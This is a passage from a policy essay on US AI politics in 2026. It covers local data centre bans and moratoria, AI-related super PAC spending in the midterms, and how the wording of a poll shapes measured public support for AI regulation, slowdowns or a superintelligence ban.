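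Vested rights protect approved data centre projects from later changes in the rules. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) adds that the owners of approved sites may gain, because they will face less new competition and can charge higher rents. Some of the ballot measures are only 180-day pauses. Kansas voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

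A 25-megawatt cap does little to limit what developers can train. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site just under the cap could run nearly 18,000 chips. Together they could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under six months. The caps are better suited to their actual purpose of keeping the largest sites away from people who worry about noise and electricity bills.

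In 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that an automatic system was still issuing some, and officials shut it down. Abbott's election opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium. She beat him in November and takes office in January.

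Public pressure got Abbott to announce a pause, and Public Citizen, an outside group, got the state to keep to it more closely. The group could do this because it could find out which permits the state had issued. An outsider who doubts a developer's promise to delay a training run has no similar record to check.

### AI in the midterms

Leading the Future, whose funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. Its main rival, Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million. Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm, Public First Action.

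| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, with two of Leading the Future's races uncalled | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

These success rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups also largely withdrew from general-election contests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

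The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The Leading the Future network made him its first target. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had at first helped Bores by making him better known. He lost the primary in June after the network spent $8 million against him, but Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result.

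Donors don't always get the policy they want when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. But opponents of regulation need much less from Congress than supporters do, because they only have to prevent 60 senators from agreeing.

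Pollsters disagree about how much AI affected the vote, largely because they asked different questions. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek event that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. A voter who cared most about the cost of living could still call data centres a major factor, especially if she blamed them for her electricity bill.

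*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and some association remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidates' view of data centres. Democrats also won in many places where other issues dominated.

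The local measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding directly on data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same event that Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions hardly differed in their votes. But people objected for many reasons. In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their own community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry.

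### "Regulate", "slow down" and "ban"

Americans strongly support AI regulation when pollsters don't specify the rules. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI even if progress slowed, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). The result is more convincing because the question mentioned slower progress. But almost any law would count as such a rule, including one as mild as SB 53.

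Support is lower for the view that AI is moving too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of adults said AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still not want a law to slow it down.

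Very few adults wanted to stop AI development completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they preferred to slow development rather than stop it. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to combine with a slowdown unless China slows down too.

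A conditional ban gets far more support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February 2026 Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely voters. Asked to choose between opposing statements, 69% chose to prohibit superintelligence until a safety condition was met. The institute's October 2025 poll, which a commenter quotes under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), found 64% against developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

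The word "until" probably explains much of the difference between these results and CBS's. A conditional ban can appeal both to people who expect proof of safety next year and to people who think nobody will ever provide it. The ban also concerns a system nobody uses yet, whereas stopping AI completely might sound like losing ChatGPT. A politician who wants to cite polling for the Sanders-Casar bill would need a poll that asks about the bill's actual terms, including the pause.

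### Whether pressure reflects public opinion

Critics of these campaigns object that a vocal minority can be mistaken for the public. The Statement on Superintelligence has more signatures than the other two letters combined, but fewer than two in every 100,000 people worldwide have signed it. The 41 local votes took place only where somebody had put the issue on the ballot, so the towns that voted aren't a random sample of American towns.

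Organisations with an interest in the result also produce much of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and published the two polls that favour one. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power, an environmental group, publicised an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres. Anthropic might benefit if the rules it supports burden its rivals more than itself, and its opponents have interests too. An activist group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the local measures.

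A good way to answer these claims is to check them against polls by organisations that aren't campaigning on AI, and against secret ballots. Gallup, AP-NORC and CBS all found majorities for caution. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed data centres, although Trump supports building them. So neither a few activists nor Anthropic invented the general wish for more control.

This reply is much weaker for any specific limit. Most of the people who told AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast have probably not considered whether developers should wait 14 days or 90 before using a new model in research. A company or campaign group that claims public support for its own number should cite a poll that asked about that number and mentioned what the public would give up.
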